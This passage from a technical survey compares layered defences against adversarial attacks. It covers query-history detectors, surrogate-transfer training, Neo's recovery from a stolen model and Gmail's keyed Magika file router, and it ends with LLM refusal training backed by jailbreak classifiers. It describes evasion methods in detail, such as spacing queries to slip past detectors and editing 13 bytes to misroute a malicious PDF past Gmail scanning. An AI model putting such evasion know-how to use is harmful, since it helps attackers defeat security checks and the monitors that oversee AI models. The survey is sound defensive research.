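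Hooda and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the detection rate for a broader class of detectors. The limit falls as the noise in the queries grows, and it rises with the false positive rate and with the average distance between ordinary images. For large images, however, it becomes restrictive only when the attacker's queries lie about as far from the original as unrelated images lie from each other. Few attacks would add that much noise, so the paper's experiments are better evidence than its theorem. In tests of Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images, noisier queries were harder to detect at any given false positive rate.

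Noise also hurts the attacker, because widely spaced queries give a poorer estimate of the gradient. Feng and colleagues' attacks used only a modest number of queries, so an attacker can probably still succeed in most cases despite the poorer estimate.

### Query detectors since 2023

Later detectors examine more than the similarity between two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to its most similar predecessor and looks for attack patterns in the resulting graph. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports detecting all six adapted attacks tested, within three queries on average, and reducing their success rate to 0%.

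Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) address false positives in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. A fixed surveillance camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames, which a similarity detector can mistake for an attack. Their system first collects similar queries, using a looser standard than earlier detectors, and then checks how the classifier's probabilities change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in ordinary video. That seems doubtful when someone is walking steadily towards the camera, since the probabilities would probably drift in one direction.

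They report detecting up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false positives, compared with 42% for other leading detectors, and say the system withstands the 2023 method. Even 6% would be a heavy burden for a busy service. Like Blacklight's, these newer results come from the defences' own designers. Lee and colleagues found another way past Blacklight, by making similar queries with different hashes.

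### Training against public surrogates

The transfer layer has developed separately. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) focus on an attacker who downloads public models to use as surrogates and can't train his own, see the target's parameters or send it many queries. They leave query attacks to other defences, such as monitoring, which is the same division of labour as in this pairing.

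Defending against transfer attacks can be treated as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack method. In a small version with four public models and PGD as the only attack method, a defender who trains a separate classifier against each model and picks among them at random can expect 73% accuracy. A single classifier trained against all four attacks scored between 90% and 96% on each.

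The full defence therefore trains one classifier on PGD images from three or four public models that were themselves trained in different ways. Sitawarin and colleagues then tested it with 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and reported the most damaging of the 264 combinations:

| Dataset | PubDef: clean accuracy | Under attack | Best standard adversarial training: clean accuracy | Under attack |
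|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 50.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

PubDef loses little accuracy on clean images, unlike Chen and colleagues' ensemble-trained classifier. It also stayed accurate against attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, the worst of these lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points more than the worst attack from training. But leaving out one of the four source models could lower accuracy by about 30 points.

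The defence is weak outside its threat model. A white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to zero, and the Square attack reduced it to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding random noise to each input provides a second preventive layer, but it raises no alarm. The noise increased accuracy under the Square attack to 79.8% and lowered clean accuracy to 88.9%.

Recent work casts doubt on the assumption about surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that defended surrogates produce better attacks on defended targets, on average, than undefended surrogates. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing that the target is defended. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that one public defence can expose private defences of the same kind. They built attacks using one system that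 cleans images before classification and ran them on eight others. With changes of at most 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

That figure probably overstates the danger to a private service, because Wang and colleagues kept the classifier the same and changed only the cleaning step, to isolate the weakness that the cleaning methods share. But the result still shows a gap in PubDef's tests. Half of its 24 surrogates were hardened models, but none was another PubDef model. An attacker could train one from the published code. Sitawarin and colleagues' threat model excludes this attack, though they acknowledge it might bypass the defence.

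### Dividing the work by route or by size

Sitatapatra and MagNet divide attacks mainly by the size of the change to the input, so an attacker can search for a size between the two layers' strengths. Dividing attacks by how the attacker learns about the target is sounder in this respect. An attacker who can't see inside the target has to learn about it from similar models, which the training defends against, or by querying it, which the detector watches for. Because the detector checks the pattern of queries, keeping the final change small doesn't help the attacker avoid it.

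The drawback is that one layer rarely catches what the other misses. In Sitatapatra, the detector still checks any image that gets past the guard. But a history detector usually couldn't distinguish a transferred image that fools PubDef from any other query. On ImageNet, PubDef misclassified 37% of images under the worst attack, including the roughly 21% it gets wrong anyway. A history detector would probably flag almost none of them, so the undetected success rate for transfer attacks is about the same as the transfer layer's error rate.

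Blacklight can also catch some transfer attackers who try again. If an attacker sends several versions of one photograph, each built on a different surrogate, it should flag the second because the versions are nearly identical. He can avoid this by using a different photograph each time, unless he needs one particular image to work.

The design also requires the defender to see the queries and keep the model secret. It suits an online service much better than the home camera, whose owner can query the model offline or extract its parameters.

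Attackers who combine queries with transfer are the hardest to assess. Chen and colleagues' surrogate attack was an early example. It queried the service with widely spaced variations of an image, trained a small surrogate on the returned labels and transferred an attack from that. It set off the fewest alarms of any attack they tried but succeeded only 14% of the time. Ensemble adversarial training cut this to 5%, so here the transfer layer did help against an attack that relied on queries.

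A better surrogate would make the mixture more dangerous, because the attacker would need fewer queries. Li and colleagues simulated the extreme case, an attacker who knows the target's exact gradient at every step. PGD then needed about three queries on average, and Blacklight missed 19% of the attacks. These attackers did not try to space out their queries. Feng and colleagues tested attackers who did, but those attackers started without a surrogate, and Feng and colleagues treated transfer attacks as a separate problem. An attacker who combined a strong surrogate with well-spaced queries would test both layers much harder than any of these experiments did.

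## Neo: replacing a leaked model and filtering attacks built on it

Neither PubDef nor Blacklight can stop someone who breaks into the server, copies the model and builds white-box attacks on it offline. Training a replacement on the same data doesn't help much, because attacks on the old model usually transfer to the new one. Collecting fresh data can take too long. For example, one set of skin-lesion photographs took 20 years to assemble.

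*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding et al., 2022) describes a system called Neo for use after such a theft. The owner replaces the stolen version with a new one and adds a filter that flags attacks built on the old one. If someone steals the new version too, the owner repeats the process. The attacker has every stolen version and its filter, knows how Neo works and holds 10% of the original training data, but can only query the current version.

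### Training a replacement

Neo's key is a set of extra training images, which Shan and colleagues call hidden distributions. For example, one version of an animal classifier could learn to label stop signs as cats, and the next could learn to label speed-limit signs as cats. In practice the images are faces from a generative network, and each class gets its own group of similar faces. Training minimises

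Σ ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ Σ ℓ(l, F(x))

The first sum covers the ordinary images x with their correct labels y. The second covers the hidden images with their assigned labels l, and λ sets its weight. Learning the hidden images shifts the network's decision surface slightly, in a direction that depends on the images chosen. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

A network might learn the faces separately from the real task, and an attacker could then target only the part that all versions share. To prevent this, Shan and colleagues add another loss term that pushes the network to represent hidden and ordinary images in the same region of its feature space.

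### The filter's test

An attacker searches for an image to which the stolen version confidently gives the wrong label. The image is fitted to that version, so even when it fools the new version, the new version is usually less confident. The filter measures this difference:

Δ(x) = maxⱼ [ ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(Fⱼ(x), y) ]

Here y is the label the new version gives, Fⱼ is the j-th stolen version, and the loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability a network assigns to y. The filter flags the image if Δ reaches a threshold that the owner sets from clean images, as in MagNet.

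Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the owner has lost two versions. The table gives the probability that each network assigns to the new version's label:

| Image | New version | First stolen | Second stolen | Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 97% | 94% | 0.02 | Accepted |
| Attack built on the first stolen version | 45% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.80 | Flagged |
| Attack built on both stolen versions | 80% | 99% | 99% | 0.21 | Accepted |
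| Attack built on the new version | 99.9% | 40% | 45% | −0.80 | Accepted |

A loss is never below zero, so Δ can't exceed the new version's own loss. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter therefore accepts any image that the new version labels with more than 74% confidence. An adversarial image that fools the new version with that much confidence gets past both layers.

### One difference, two effects

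Shan and colleagues analyse the filter with a simplified model in which the old and new versions are straight lines with the same slope, separated by an offset D. Suppose an attack's error is at most 0.1 on the old version, and the attack transfers if its error on the new one is at most 0.5. When D is above 0.6, no attack transfers. The published theorem gives this limit as 0.4, but its proof shows only that some attacks fail above 0.4. When D is 0.4, every attack transfers, but for 95% of them the gap in squared loss between the two versions is more than 0.088. When D is 0.2, that figure falls to 0.004, and when D is zero there is no gap.

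The offset thus determines both whether an attack transfers and how easily the filter can detect it. Neo's two layers are therefore closer to one mechanism than to two, and an attack that exploits what the model versions have in common weakens both. MagNet's reformer and detectors, by contrast, could fail on different images for different reasons.

However, the alarm works with much smaller differences between versions than prevention requires. In Neo's experiments, an average of 86.6% of attacks transferred to the next version when the filter was off, so the new version prevented little by itself. The filter still caught more than 98% of attacks when the versions' hidden images were very similar, as long as the average inputs to the image generator differed by a total of at least 0.4 out of a possible 512.

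### How many thefts Neo can withstand

Shan and colleagues tested Neo on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, skin-lesion images covering seven types of skin cancer, and face images of 1,283 people. They ran PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the elastic-net attack (EAD), each set to produce a particular wrong class. After one model was stolen, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate and at least 98.9% at a 1% rate, so about 1% of attacks or fewer succeeded undetected.

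An attacker who has stolen several versions of the model can search for one image that fools all of them, as Carlini and Wagner did with their copies of MagNet. Such an image is less closely fitted to any single version. For PGD on CIFAR-10, Δ fell from 1.62 with one stolen version to 0.60 with seven, and the filter's detection rate fell to 81%.

Shan and colleagues count a model as recovered if no more than 20% of attacks succeed against the new version and its filter. The table shows the average number of thefts from which Neo could recover, with 5% false positives:

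| Task | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin cancer | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

The 20% limit is lenient, since an attacker who succeeds that often needs only about five attempts. The false positive rate is also high for some uses: a hospital would have to recheck one clean scan in 20. With a threshold strict enough to avoid all false positives, Neo could still recover from at least four thefts by a PGD attacker.

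The alternatives did much worse. Shan and colleagues adapted several methods that train sets of models to resist one another's attacks, as well as their own group's honeypot detector, which other researchers had already partly broken. Each recovered from fewer than two thefts on average.

Heavier attacks were easier to catch, as with Sitatapatra's detector, but for a different reason. More optimisation fits the image more closely to the stolen versions, which widens the gap. This suggests that an attacker should use lighter attacks, and Shan and colleagues tested several ways of doing so.

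### Attackers who try to close the gap

The first group of adaptive attacks in the table searches for images that fit the stolen versions less closely, and the second changes the stolen versions before attacking them.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Average recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | Makes no attempt to evade the filter | 7.1 to 7.9 |
| Augmentation | Randomly transforms the image or drops pixels during the search | 6.3 to 7.3 |
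| Weaker attacks | Uses DeepFool or SPSA, which needs no gradients | At least 6.2 |
| Low confidence | Aims for a probability of 90% to 99% instead of 100% | 6.7 to 7.7 |
| Backing away | Moves the image off its best point by the size of the threshold | Down by less than 1 |
| Pruning | Deletes some of the stolen versions' weights and retrains them | Down to about 5.5 |
| Surrogates | Trains new networks on the stolen versions' answers | Down by up to 1.6 |
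| Unlearning | Tries to remove the hidden data and add his own | 5.4 to 8.3 |

Another type of attack matched the internal features of ordinary images from the target class. Fewer than 32% of these attacks transferred, and the filter caught 92% of the ones that did.

Most of these attacks involve the same trade-off, because an image that fits the stolen versions less closely is also less likely to fool the new one. Unlearning weakened the defense most on CIFAR-10, where it cut the number of recoveries from 7.1 to 5.4, but it made the attacker's results worse on the skin-cancer task.

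Counting recoveries can hide a useful attack. When the attacker backed away from the best point, fewer than 36% of the images transferred, but 37% of those evaded the filter, so up to 13% of all the images succeeded undetected. Shan and colleagues don't say how many stolen versions the attacker used. If it was one, this attack did more than ten times as well as ordinary PGD, but the recovery count barely reflects it because 13% is below the 20% limit.

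None of the attacks included the filter's test in its loss, unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet. An attacker with several stolen versions could include the test by treating each version in turn as the new one and penalising any gap between it and the others. Independent researchers don't appear to have published an attack on Neo, so it's unclear how well this would work.

### Choosing the hidden data

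Some of the same researchers later obtained much weaker results for Neo's original design. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) argue that choosing the hidden data at random often produces versions that are too similar. They illustrate this with a classifier that separates two groups of points with a straight line. Adding one hidden point tilts the line. Two versions whose lines tilt in opposite directions may share no attacks, but two random points tilt the line the same way half the time.

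For a neural network, Ding and colleagues pick points just outside a class's usual region of feature space and alter generated images until their features match one of those points. They train 50 candidate networks, each with different hidden data. After each theft, they attack the candidates using all the versions stolen so far and deploy the candidate that resists best.

The table shows the success of PGD against the eighth version on CIFAR-10, when the attacker holds the previous seven:

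| Hidden data | Success without filter | Success with filter | Transferred attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random, as in Neo | 99.9% | 56.1% | 44% |
| Chosen by search | 75.2% | 22.5% | 70% |

Ding and colleagues selected the candidates only for resistance to transfer, but the filter also caught a larger share of the attacks that still transferred. One would expect this if both layers depend on the same difference between versions.

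The 56.1% is hard to reconcile with the original finding that Neo could recover from seven thefts on CIFAR-10, but the set-ups differed. Ding and colleagues trained each network for 20 passes through the data instead of 100, added hidden data to only one class in this test, and did not report a false positive rate for the filter. The number of recoveries evidently depends a good deal on such choices. Even with hidden data chosen by search, attacks succeeded 20% of the time after four thefts and 25% after five, so by Neo's own limit the improved system recovered from about four.

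Shin, Yun and Bae (2026), in *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure*, respond to model theft without an alarm. They keep the original network fixed and insert a small module near its input to clean up features that an attack has distorted. After each theft, they reset the module and retrain it on attacks built on the stolen version. Retraining the module with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data restored accuracy under standard transfer attacks to about 74% on two networks. Retraining the whole network eventually reached 75% on one and 82% on the other.

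Shin and colleagues also simulated an attacker who keeps up to 30 stolen versions. Accuracy stayed stable if the defender trained the module on attacks that averaged the gradients of all those versions. They compare this with the eight to ten thefts that Neo could withstand, but Neo's limit is the point at which 20% of attacks reach a chosen wrong class, whereas Shin and colleagues track overall accuracy. Their defender also trained on much the same kind of attack as the one used in the test. Because the main network never changes, an attacker who steals it once could train his own cleaning modules and use them to craft attacks, which Shin and colleagues did not test.

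### The cost of a replacement, and the current version

Neo needs a full training run for each new version, and choosing among 50 candidates takes far more computation. Ding and colleagues' timings imply about 10 hours of training on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and nearly two days for the skin-cancer task. The computation required kept them from testing ImageNet. An owner can train spare versions in advance and swap one in as soon as they discover a theft.

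The filter also needs extra computation, because it runs every input through all the stolen versions. After seven thefts, the time to classify an image rises from 5 to 35 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 13 to 91 on ImageNet, although running the versions in parallel would reduce the delay.

Keeping the old versions on the server is also a security problem, because someone who breaks in for the first time after seven earlier thefts gets all eight versions at once. The limit on recoveries therefore applies to the model's whole life, even if each theft is by a different attacker.

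Neo doesn't protect the current version from someone who has already stolen it. The filter flags images that fit an old version better than the new one, but an attack built on the new version fits the new version better. In the example above, such an attack had a Δ of −0.80, well below the threshold. The first version has no filter, since there is no earlier version to compare it with.

Protection therefore resumes only when the owner notices the theft and deploys another version. Shan and colleagues expect the owner to learn of it from intrusion-detection systems or from signs of attacks on the service. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes a related defence that replaces a whole pool of models after a fixed number of queries, without waiting for a warning. Replacing Neo's versions on a similar schedule would limit how long a stolen copy of the current one stayed useful, but the owner would have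 to add each replaced version to the filter without knowing whether anyone had stolen it.

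## Gmail's file-type model: a keyed layer in a working security system

Neo is for owners whose model has been stolen, whereas Google had released one of its models publicly. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to help decide how to scan attachments, and the public copy had exactly the same parameters. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika and tested six ways of making the production model differ from the public one. They then worked with Google engineers to put the most effective one into Gmail. Like Sitatapatra, it uses a secret key, but it scrambles the classifier's input instead of changing its layers.

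### How Magika routes a file

Magika identifies the type of data in a file. Older tools do this with hand-written signatures, which small edits can break. For example, *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a line of JavaScript that the Unix `file` command recognised only without spaces around the equals sign.

Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and assigns a probability to every file type it supports. The first version supported 113 types, averaged an F1 of 99% on 1.2 million test files and took about 6 milliseconds per file on one processor. Version 1.0 supports more than 200 types, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). Google's project page, *Magika*, reports that the tool processes hundreds of billions of files a week, routing files from Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing to the appropriate scanners.

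Gmail needs to route attachments to suitable scanners because thorough malware scanners are slow and specialised. It first runs a fast check for signatures of known malware. It then uses Magika and some older file-type tools to choose a scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. Rules about file extensions also block some attachments and send others straight to a particular scanner.

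The scanner raises the alarm about malware, but it depends on the router, so one error can defeat both stages. A PDF that Magika misclassifies may never reach the PDF scanner, whereas an image that got past MagNet's reformer still had to evade its detectors.

### Thirteen bytes

Because the public and production models were identical, Nasr and colleagues had white-box access to the production model. They tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. When they ignored whether the altered files would still open, changing five bytes made Magika misidentify them 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript, and required the altered files to keep working. Changing 13 bytes gave a 90% success rate in every format, and with no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

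Thirteen bytes is less than 1% of the bytes Magika reads. With the Gmail team's permission, Nasr and colleagues also sent one malicious PDF through the whole system to their own account. The files in this demonstration were the only ones for which they checked that the malware still worked.

Enough noise makes a photograph unrecognisable, but a malicious program remains malicious after a thousand edits if it still runs. Nasr and colleagues therefore use the number of changed bytes to compare defences, not as a limit on the attacker. This weakens the usual argument for pairing prevention with detection. A keyed layer may force the attacker to change more bytes, but 50 changed bytes aren't inherently more suspicious than 13, so a detector doesn't automatically benefit.

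### Making the private model different

In the tests of defences, the attacker knows the public model, the training code and the defence method, but not the production model's parameters or secrets. The attacker also has about 20 million files from similar sources and can use them to train surrogate models.

The simplest defence is to retrain the model from a different random start. An attack built on one surrogate then succeeded 35% of the time with 10 bytes changed. Nasr and colleagues compare this with 90% for the white-box attack, but that attack had already reached 90% with five bytes, so the true drop at 10 is probably a little larger. But when the attacker trained more surrogates and looked for edits that misled all of them, the success rate approached the white-box level, much as it had when Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet with 32 copies.

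Changing the architecture helped more against an attacker who had only the public model. A better-equipped attacker trained networks with varying numbers and sizes of layers and kept those with at least 95% accuracy. The more networks he had, the fewer bytes he needed to change. Nasr and colleagues say that even this approach can't guarantee the attack will succeed against a defender with a lot of computing power.

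Next they changed which bytes the model reads. The production model still read 1,536 bytes, but from three segments whose positions and lengths were secret. This made attacks from a single surrogate much less effective, since editing a byte that the model never reads has no effect. But an attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with random positions succeeded more than 90% of the time, and one who first narrowed down the positions by querying the service needed less computation. There are many possible segments, but they overlap heavily. Two 512-byte segments that start 100 bytes apart share 80% of their contents, so a surrogate with the wrong secret may still read most of the right bytes.

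Nasr and colleagues adversarially trained the private model on files altered to fool the public one, whereas ensemble adversarial training draws on several models. The trained model resisted attacks that changed up to roughly as many bytes as were changed in training, but larger attacks almost always succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training used 10-byte changes, and below 90% with 15-byte changes. If real traffic resembles the test set, which has equal numbers of each file type, a drop of two percentage points means two billion more errors per 100 billion files.

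The fifth method, similarity unpairing, comes from earlier work by Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin. It alters the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. The public model trains on

ℓ(F_pub(x), y) + λ · cos(g_pub, g_priv)

where the first term is the usual loss, g_pub and g_priv are the two models' gradients with respect to the input, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, it is 0.96 for the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3).

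Unpairing reduced the transfer of attacks from the public model and barely affected accuracy. The attacker responded by using the same method to make more variants of the public model, and then needed far fewer bytes for 90% success. This is to be expected because pushing one public model away from the private one doesn't control the other models an attacker can train.

### One round of AES

The measure Google deployed uses a single round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. Before classification, the production system splits Magika's 1,536 input bytes into 96 blocks and applies the round to each block with a secret key. The model trains on files scrambled in the same way, so it learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes.

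AES first combines each byte with a byte of the key and replaces the result using a fixed table. The percent sign that begins a PDF is byte 37. These steps turn 37 into 63 if the key byte is 0, and into 150 if the key byte is 16. If an attacker changes the 37 to 38, the scrambled value rises from 63 to 247 under the first key but falls from 150 to 5 under the second. An edit that misleads a model using one key may therefore have an unrelated effect on a model using another.

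An ordinary round then rearranges the bytes in the block and mixes them in groups of four, so changing one input byte affects four output bytes. This makes the key harder for training to cancel than the key in Sitatapatra's guard, which training can cancel by rescaling a matrix.

Full AES has 10 to 14 rounds, depending on key length. Even two ordinary rounds spread a change in one byte across the whole block. After all the rounds, two blocks that differ by one character look unrelated, so a classifier could recognise little beyond exact copies of blocks it had seen. Nasr and colleagues found that one round barely reduced accuracy, but that accuracy dropped significantly as they added more.

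The Gmail layer uses AES to encrypt each block separately, so identical blocks produce identical output. Cryptographers usually avoid this mode because it reveals patterns in the data, but a classifier needs those patterns. When Nasr and colleagues instead chained each block to the one before, a difference early in the file altered everything after it, and the classifier performed much worse.

A single round of AES is also weak encryption. Someone who could see the bytes before and after it could probably recover the key fairly easily. The attacker sees only how Gmail treats his file, so the protection depends on hiding the scrambled bytes and the model, rather than on the strength of full AES.

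The extra computation takes less than a microsecond per file. Changing the key means retraining the model, but that takes little computing power by Google's standards. Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original Magika in just under seven days on one graphics card.

Nasr and colleagues suspect the method works because file types differ so much that their patterns survive the scrambling. They expect it might reduce accuracy more on tasks with subtler patterns.

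### The test with 512 surrogates

To test the AES layer, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 surrogate models, each with its own key and random start. The attacker searched for edits that fooled all the surrogates, then tried them on the protected model. Changing 50 bytes, about 3% of the input, succeeded only 20% of the time. This attacker has considerable resources, since training 512 surrogates at the original Magika's speed would take almost ten years on one graphics card.

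The 20% success rate may overstate transfer, because Nasr and colleagues found that changing many bytes at random can also cause errors. Some of these files might have fooled the model even if no surrogate had been used. Still, an attacker can try more than once, and if attempts were independent, four would give a better than even chance of at least one success.

The choice of surrogates raises a larger doubt, because all 512 used AES themselves. Research on keyed image classifiers suggests that an attacker may sometimes do better with an ordinary, unkeyed model. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defence that scrambles an image in small blocks under a secret key, much as the Gmail layer scrambles a file. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya, 2022) tested attacks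 on ResNet18 networks protected this way. The table shows how often one gradient-based attack transferred. The keyed surrogate shuffled pixels within 4 × 4 blocks, using a different key from the target's.

| Target's protection | Attack built on an ordinary network | Attack built on the keyed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels, 4 × 4 blocks | 99% | 26% |
| Shuffled pixels, 16 × 16 blocks | 56% | 7% |
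| Encrypted pixel values, 4 × 4 blocks | 82% | 4% |
| Encrypted pixel values, 16 × 16 blocks | 24% | 4% |

Attacks from the ordinary network worked far better against every target. The keyed surrogate's attacks fooled even an unprotected network only 10% of the time, which suggests the keyed model was a poor surrogate. Testing keyed models only against one another can therefore make the targets look stronger than they are.

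This doesn't always happen. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) adapted a public ImageNet network to shuffled images by retraining only its first and last layers. The adapted network's accuracy was 72% on clean images, 65% under attacks built on the public network and 71% under attacks built with a guessed key. For an earlier keyed network, they list 67% under attacks on the public network but only 10% under attacks with a guessed key. Neither kind of surrogate reliably produces the stronger attack, so a defender has to test both.

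Nasr and colleagues conclude that the open-source version gives an attacker no advantage against a model protected this way. The experiment with 512 keyed surrogates doesn't fully support that, because it leaves out attacks built on ordinary Magika models. The researchers acknowledge that attacks from entirely unrelated models might transfer, and that the layer won't stop an attacker who obtains the key and parameters or who can make a very large number of queries.

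### What the attacker learns from knowing about a defence

Google's layer is public knowledge, and Nasr and colleagues released its code. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* examines a narrower disclosure, in which an attacker learns only whether a model has a defence. Its experiments used nine transfer attacks on image classifiers and 181 models in all.

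Attacks worked best when the surrogate model was the same type as the target, ordinary or defended. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on ordinary models raised the error rate of defended targets by an average of 2.5 percentage points, while attacks built on defended models raised it by 7 to 9. For ordinary targets, the increases were 71 points with ordinary surrogates and 15 to 22 with defended ones.

The study measures how much it helps the attacker to know the defender's choice, using a game in which each side picks an ordinary or a defended model. These are the target's error rates on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, a version of FGSM designed to transfer well:

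| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender announces that the target has a defence, the attacker chooses a defended surrogate and gets 36.4%. The defender can instead keep the choice secret and use an ordinary model with probability q. The attacker's two options are equally good when

58.2q + 30.0(1 − q) = 34.8q + 36.4(1 − q)

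which gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.1% either way. Secrecy saves the defender about a third of a percentage point. Across the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, the saving was never more than about one point, and in seven of them it was zero.

Secrecy helps more against an attacker who guesses wrong. If he assumes that a defended target is ordinary, he succeeds 30.0% of the time instead of 36.4%. A sensible attacker would assume that a major e-mail service has defences, so Google probably lost little by disclosing this one. In the test with 512 surrogates, the attacker also knew about the AES layer, so the 20% result already includes the effect of disclosing it.

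*Defense That Attacks* reports a stronger effect from surrogates hardened by adversarial training. The study trained 36 ImageNet architectures both normally and on adversarial examples, then measured transfer from four small architectures to eight larger ones. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better attacks:

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
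| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Both studies found that hardened surrogates work better against hardened targets. Their results differ for ordinary targets, where hardened surrogates did better in *Defense That Attacks* and much worse in the transparency study. The degree of hardening may explain this difference. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models against changes of only 2/255 and attacked with changes of 16/255. The transparency study used models from a public robustness benchmark and limited its attacks to 4/255 or 8/255. Lightly hardened models may learn features that many other models share while remaining similar enough to ordinary models for attacks to transfer.

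Hardened surrogates can also work against keyed models. Attacks built on a single hardened model with no key cut the accuracy of LINAC, the keyed image defence by Rusu and colleagues, to 39%. That is about half the accuracy LINAC kept against attacks built on their ten keyed copies. These results all concern images, and file bytes may behave differently. Still, a few hardened surrogates would usefully supplement the 512 keyed ones and take far less compute to train.

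### What an alarm would add

The AES layer is meant only to keep the router's output correct. If an attack gets past it, the layer raises no alarm, and the file goes to an unsuitable scanner.

Magika already produces one possible signal. Fratantonio and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each file type, chosen so that 99% of the labels above it are correct. If no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic label such as "unknown". Nasr and colleagues say Google reported that about 3% of files went unidentified. Gmail could send all of these to every scanner, which would be about three billion of every 100 billion files it processes. This would catch attacks that push Magika's confidence below the threshold, but not those that produce a wrong label with high confidence.

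Gmail could also compare Magika's label with one from an older signature tool, such as the Unix file command. In Fratantonio and colleagues' tests, that command had an F1 of 100% on PDFs and Windows programs, so a disagreement about one of these would be a strong warning. Its F1 was 81% on JavaScript and 1% on PowerShell, so ordinary scripts would constantly trigger false alarms. An attacker can also try to mislead the signature tool, as Nasr and colleagues did in their demonstration.

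A third option resembles Neo's filter. Gmail could run each file through both the public Magika and the keyed model, and raise an alarm when they disagree. This would catch edits that fool only one of the models. If each model labels 99% of ordinary files correctly, they disagree on at most 2% of those files. The second model would add about 6 milliseconds per file, which is far more than the AES step adds but much less than running every scanner would.

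To avoid this alarm, an attacker would have to make both models give the same wrong answer. This is fairly easy with the public model, since he has its parameters. But he would also have to make the keyed model choose that particular wrong type, whereas at present almost any wrong type may do. Chen and colleagues' tests showed that a particular wrong answer is usually harder to produce with a transferred attack. An alarm based on disagreement could therefore strengthen the preventive layer as well as back it up, though it would need testing against an attacker who targets both models at once.

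False alarms would also do less damage here than in many other systems. MagNet rejects an image that sets off its detectors, but Gmail could deliver a harmless attachment after a few extra scans. The false positive rate would then determine how much extra scanning Google pays for, and users would notice little more than a short delay.

None of these checks would detect an attacker who sends many variants of a file to his own accounts and watches which ones arrive. Detecting him would require a record of past attachments, like Blacklight's record of past queries, but he could make his variants look unrelated with the spacing method that defeated Blacklight. He can also vary a file more freely than an image, because he can change large parts of it without affecting what the program does.

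## Language models: refusal training backed by classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses both layers, whereas Gmail's keyed layer has no alarm behind it. A large language model answers a written request by generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The preventive layer is the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The alarm detectors are classifiers that check the request, the answer or the model's internal activations. When one of them flags an exchange, the user gets a refusal or, in some newer systems, an answer from a less capable model.

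A jailbreak, the language-model counterpart of an adversarial example, is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field such as chemical weapons. They reason that a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps. If he had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, he would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because a strategy that works at one step probably works at the others.

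### How text differs from images

An attacker who alters a photograph usually has to stay close to the original, but an attacker writing a jailbreak has no original to preserve and can rewrite the whole prompt. Neither refusal training nor the classifiers can therefore rely on the size of the change. This removes the trade-off behind Sitatapatra, where changes large enough to transfer between models were supposed to trigger the detector.

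Jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this with two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The researchers take the gap between the two as a sign that attackers could find jailbreaks that do even less damage to the answers.

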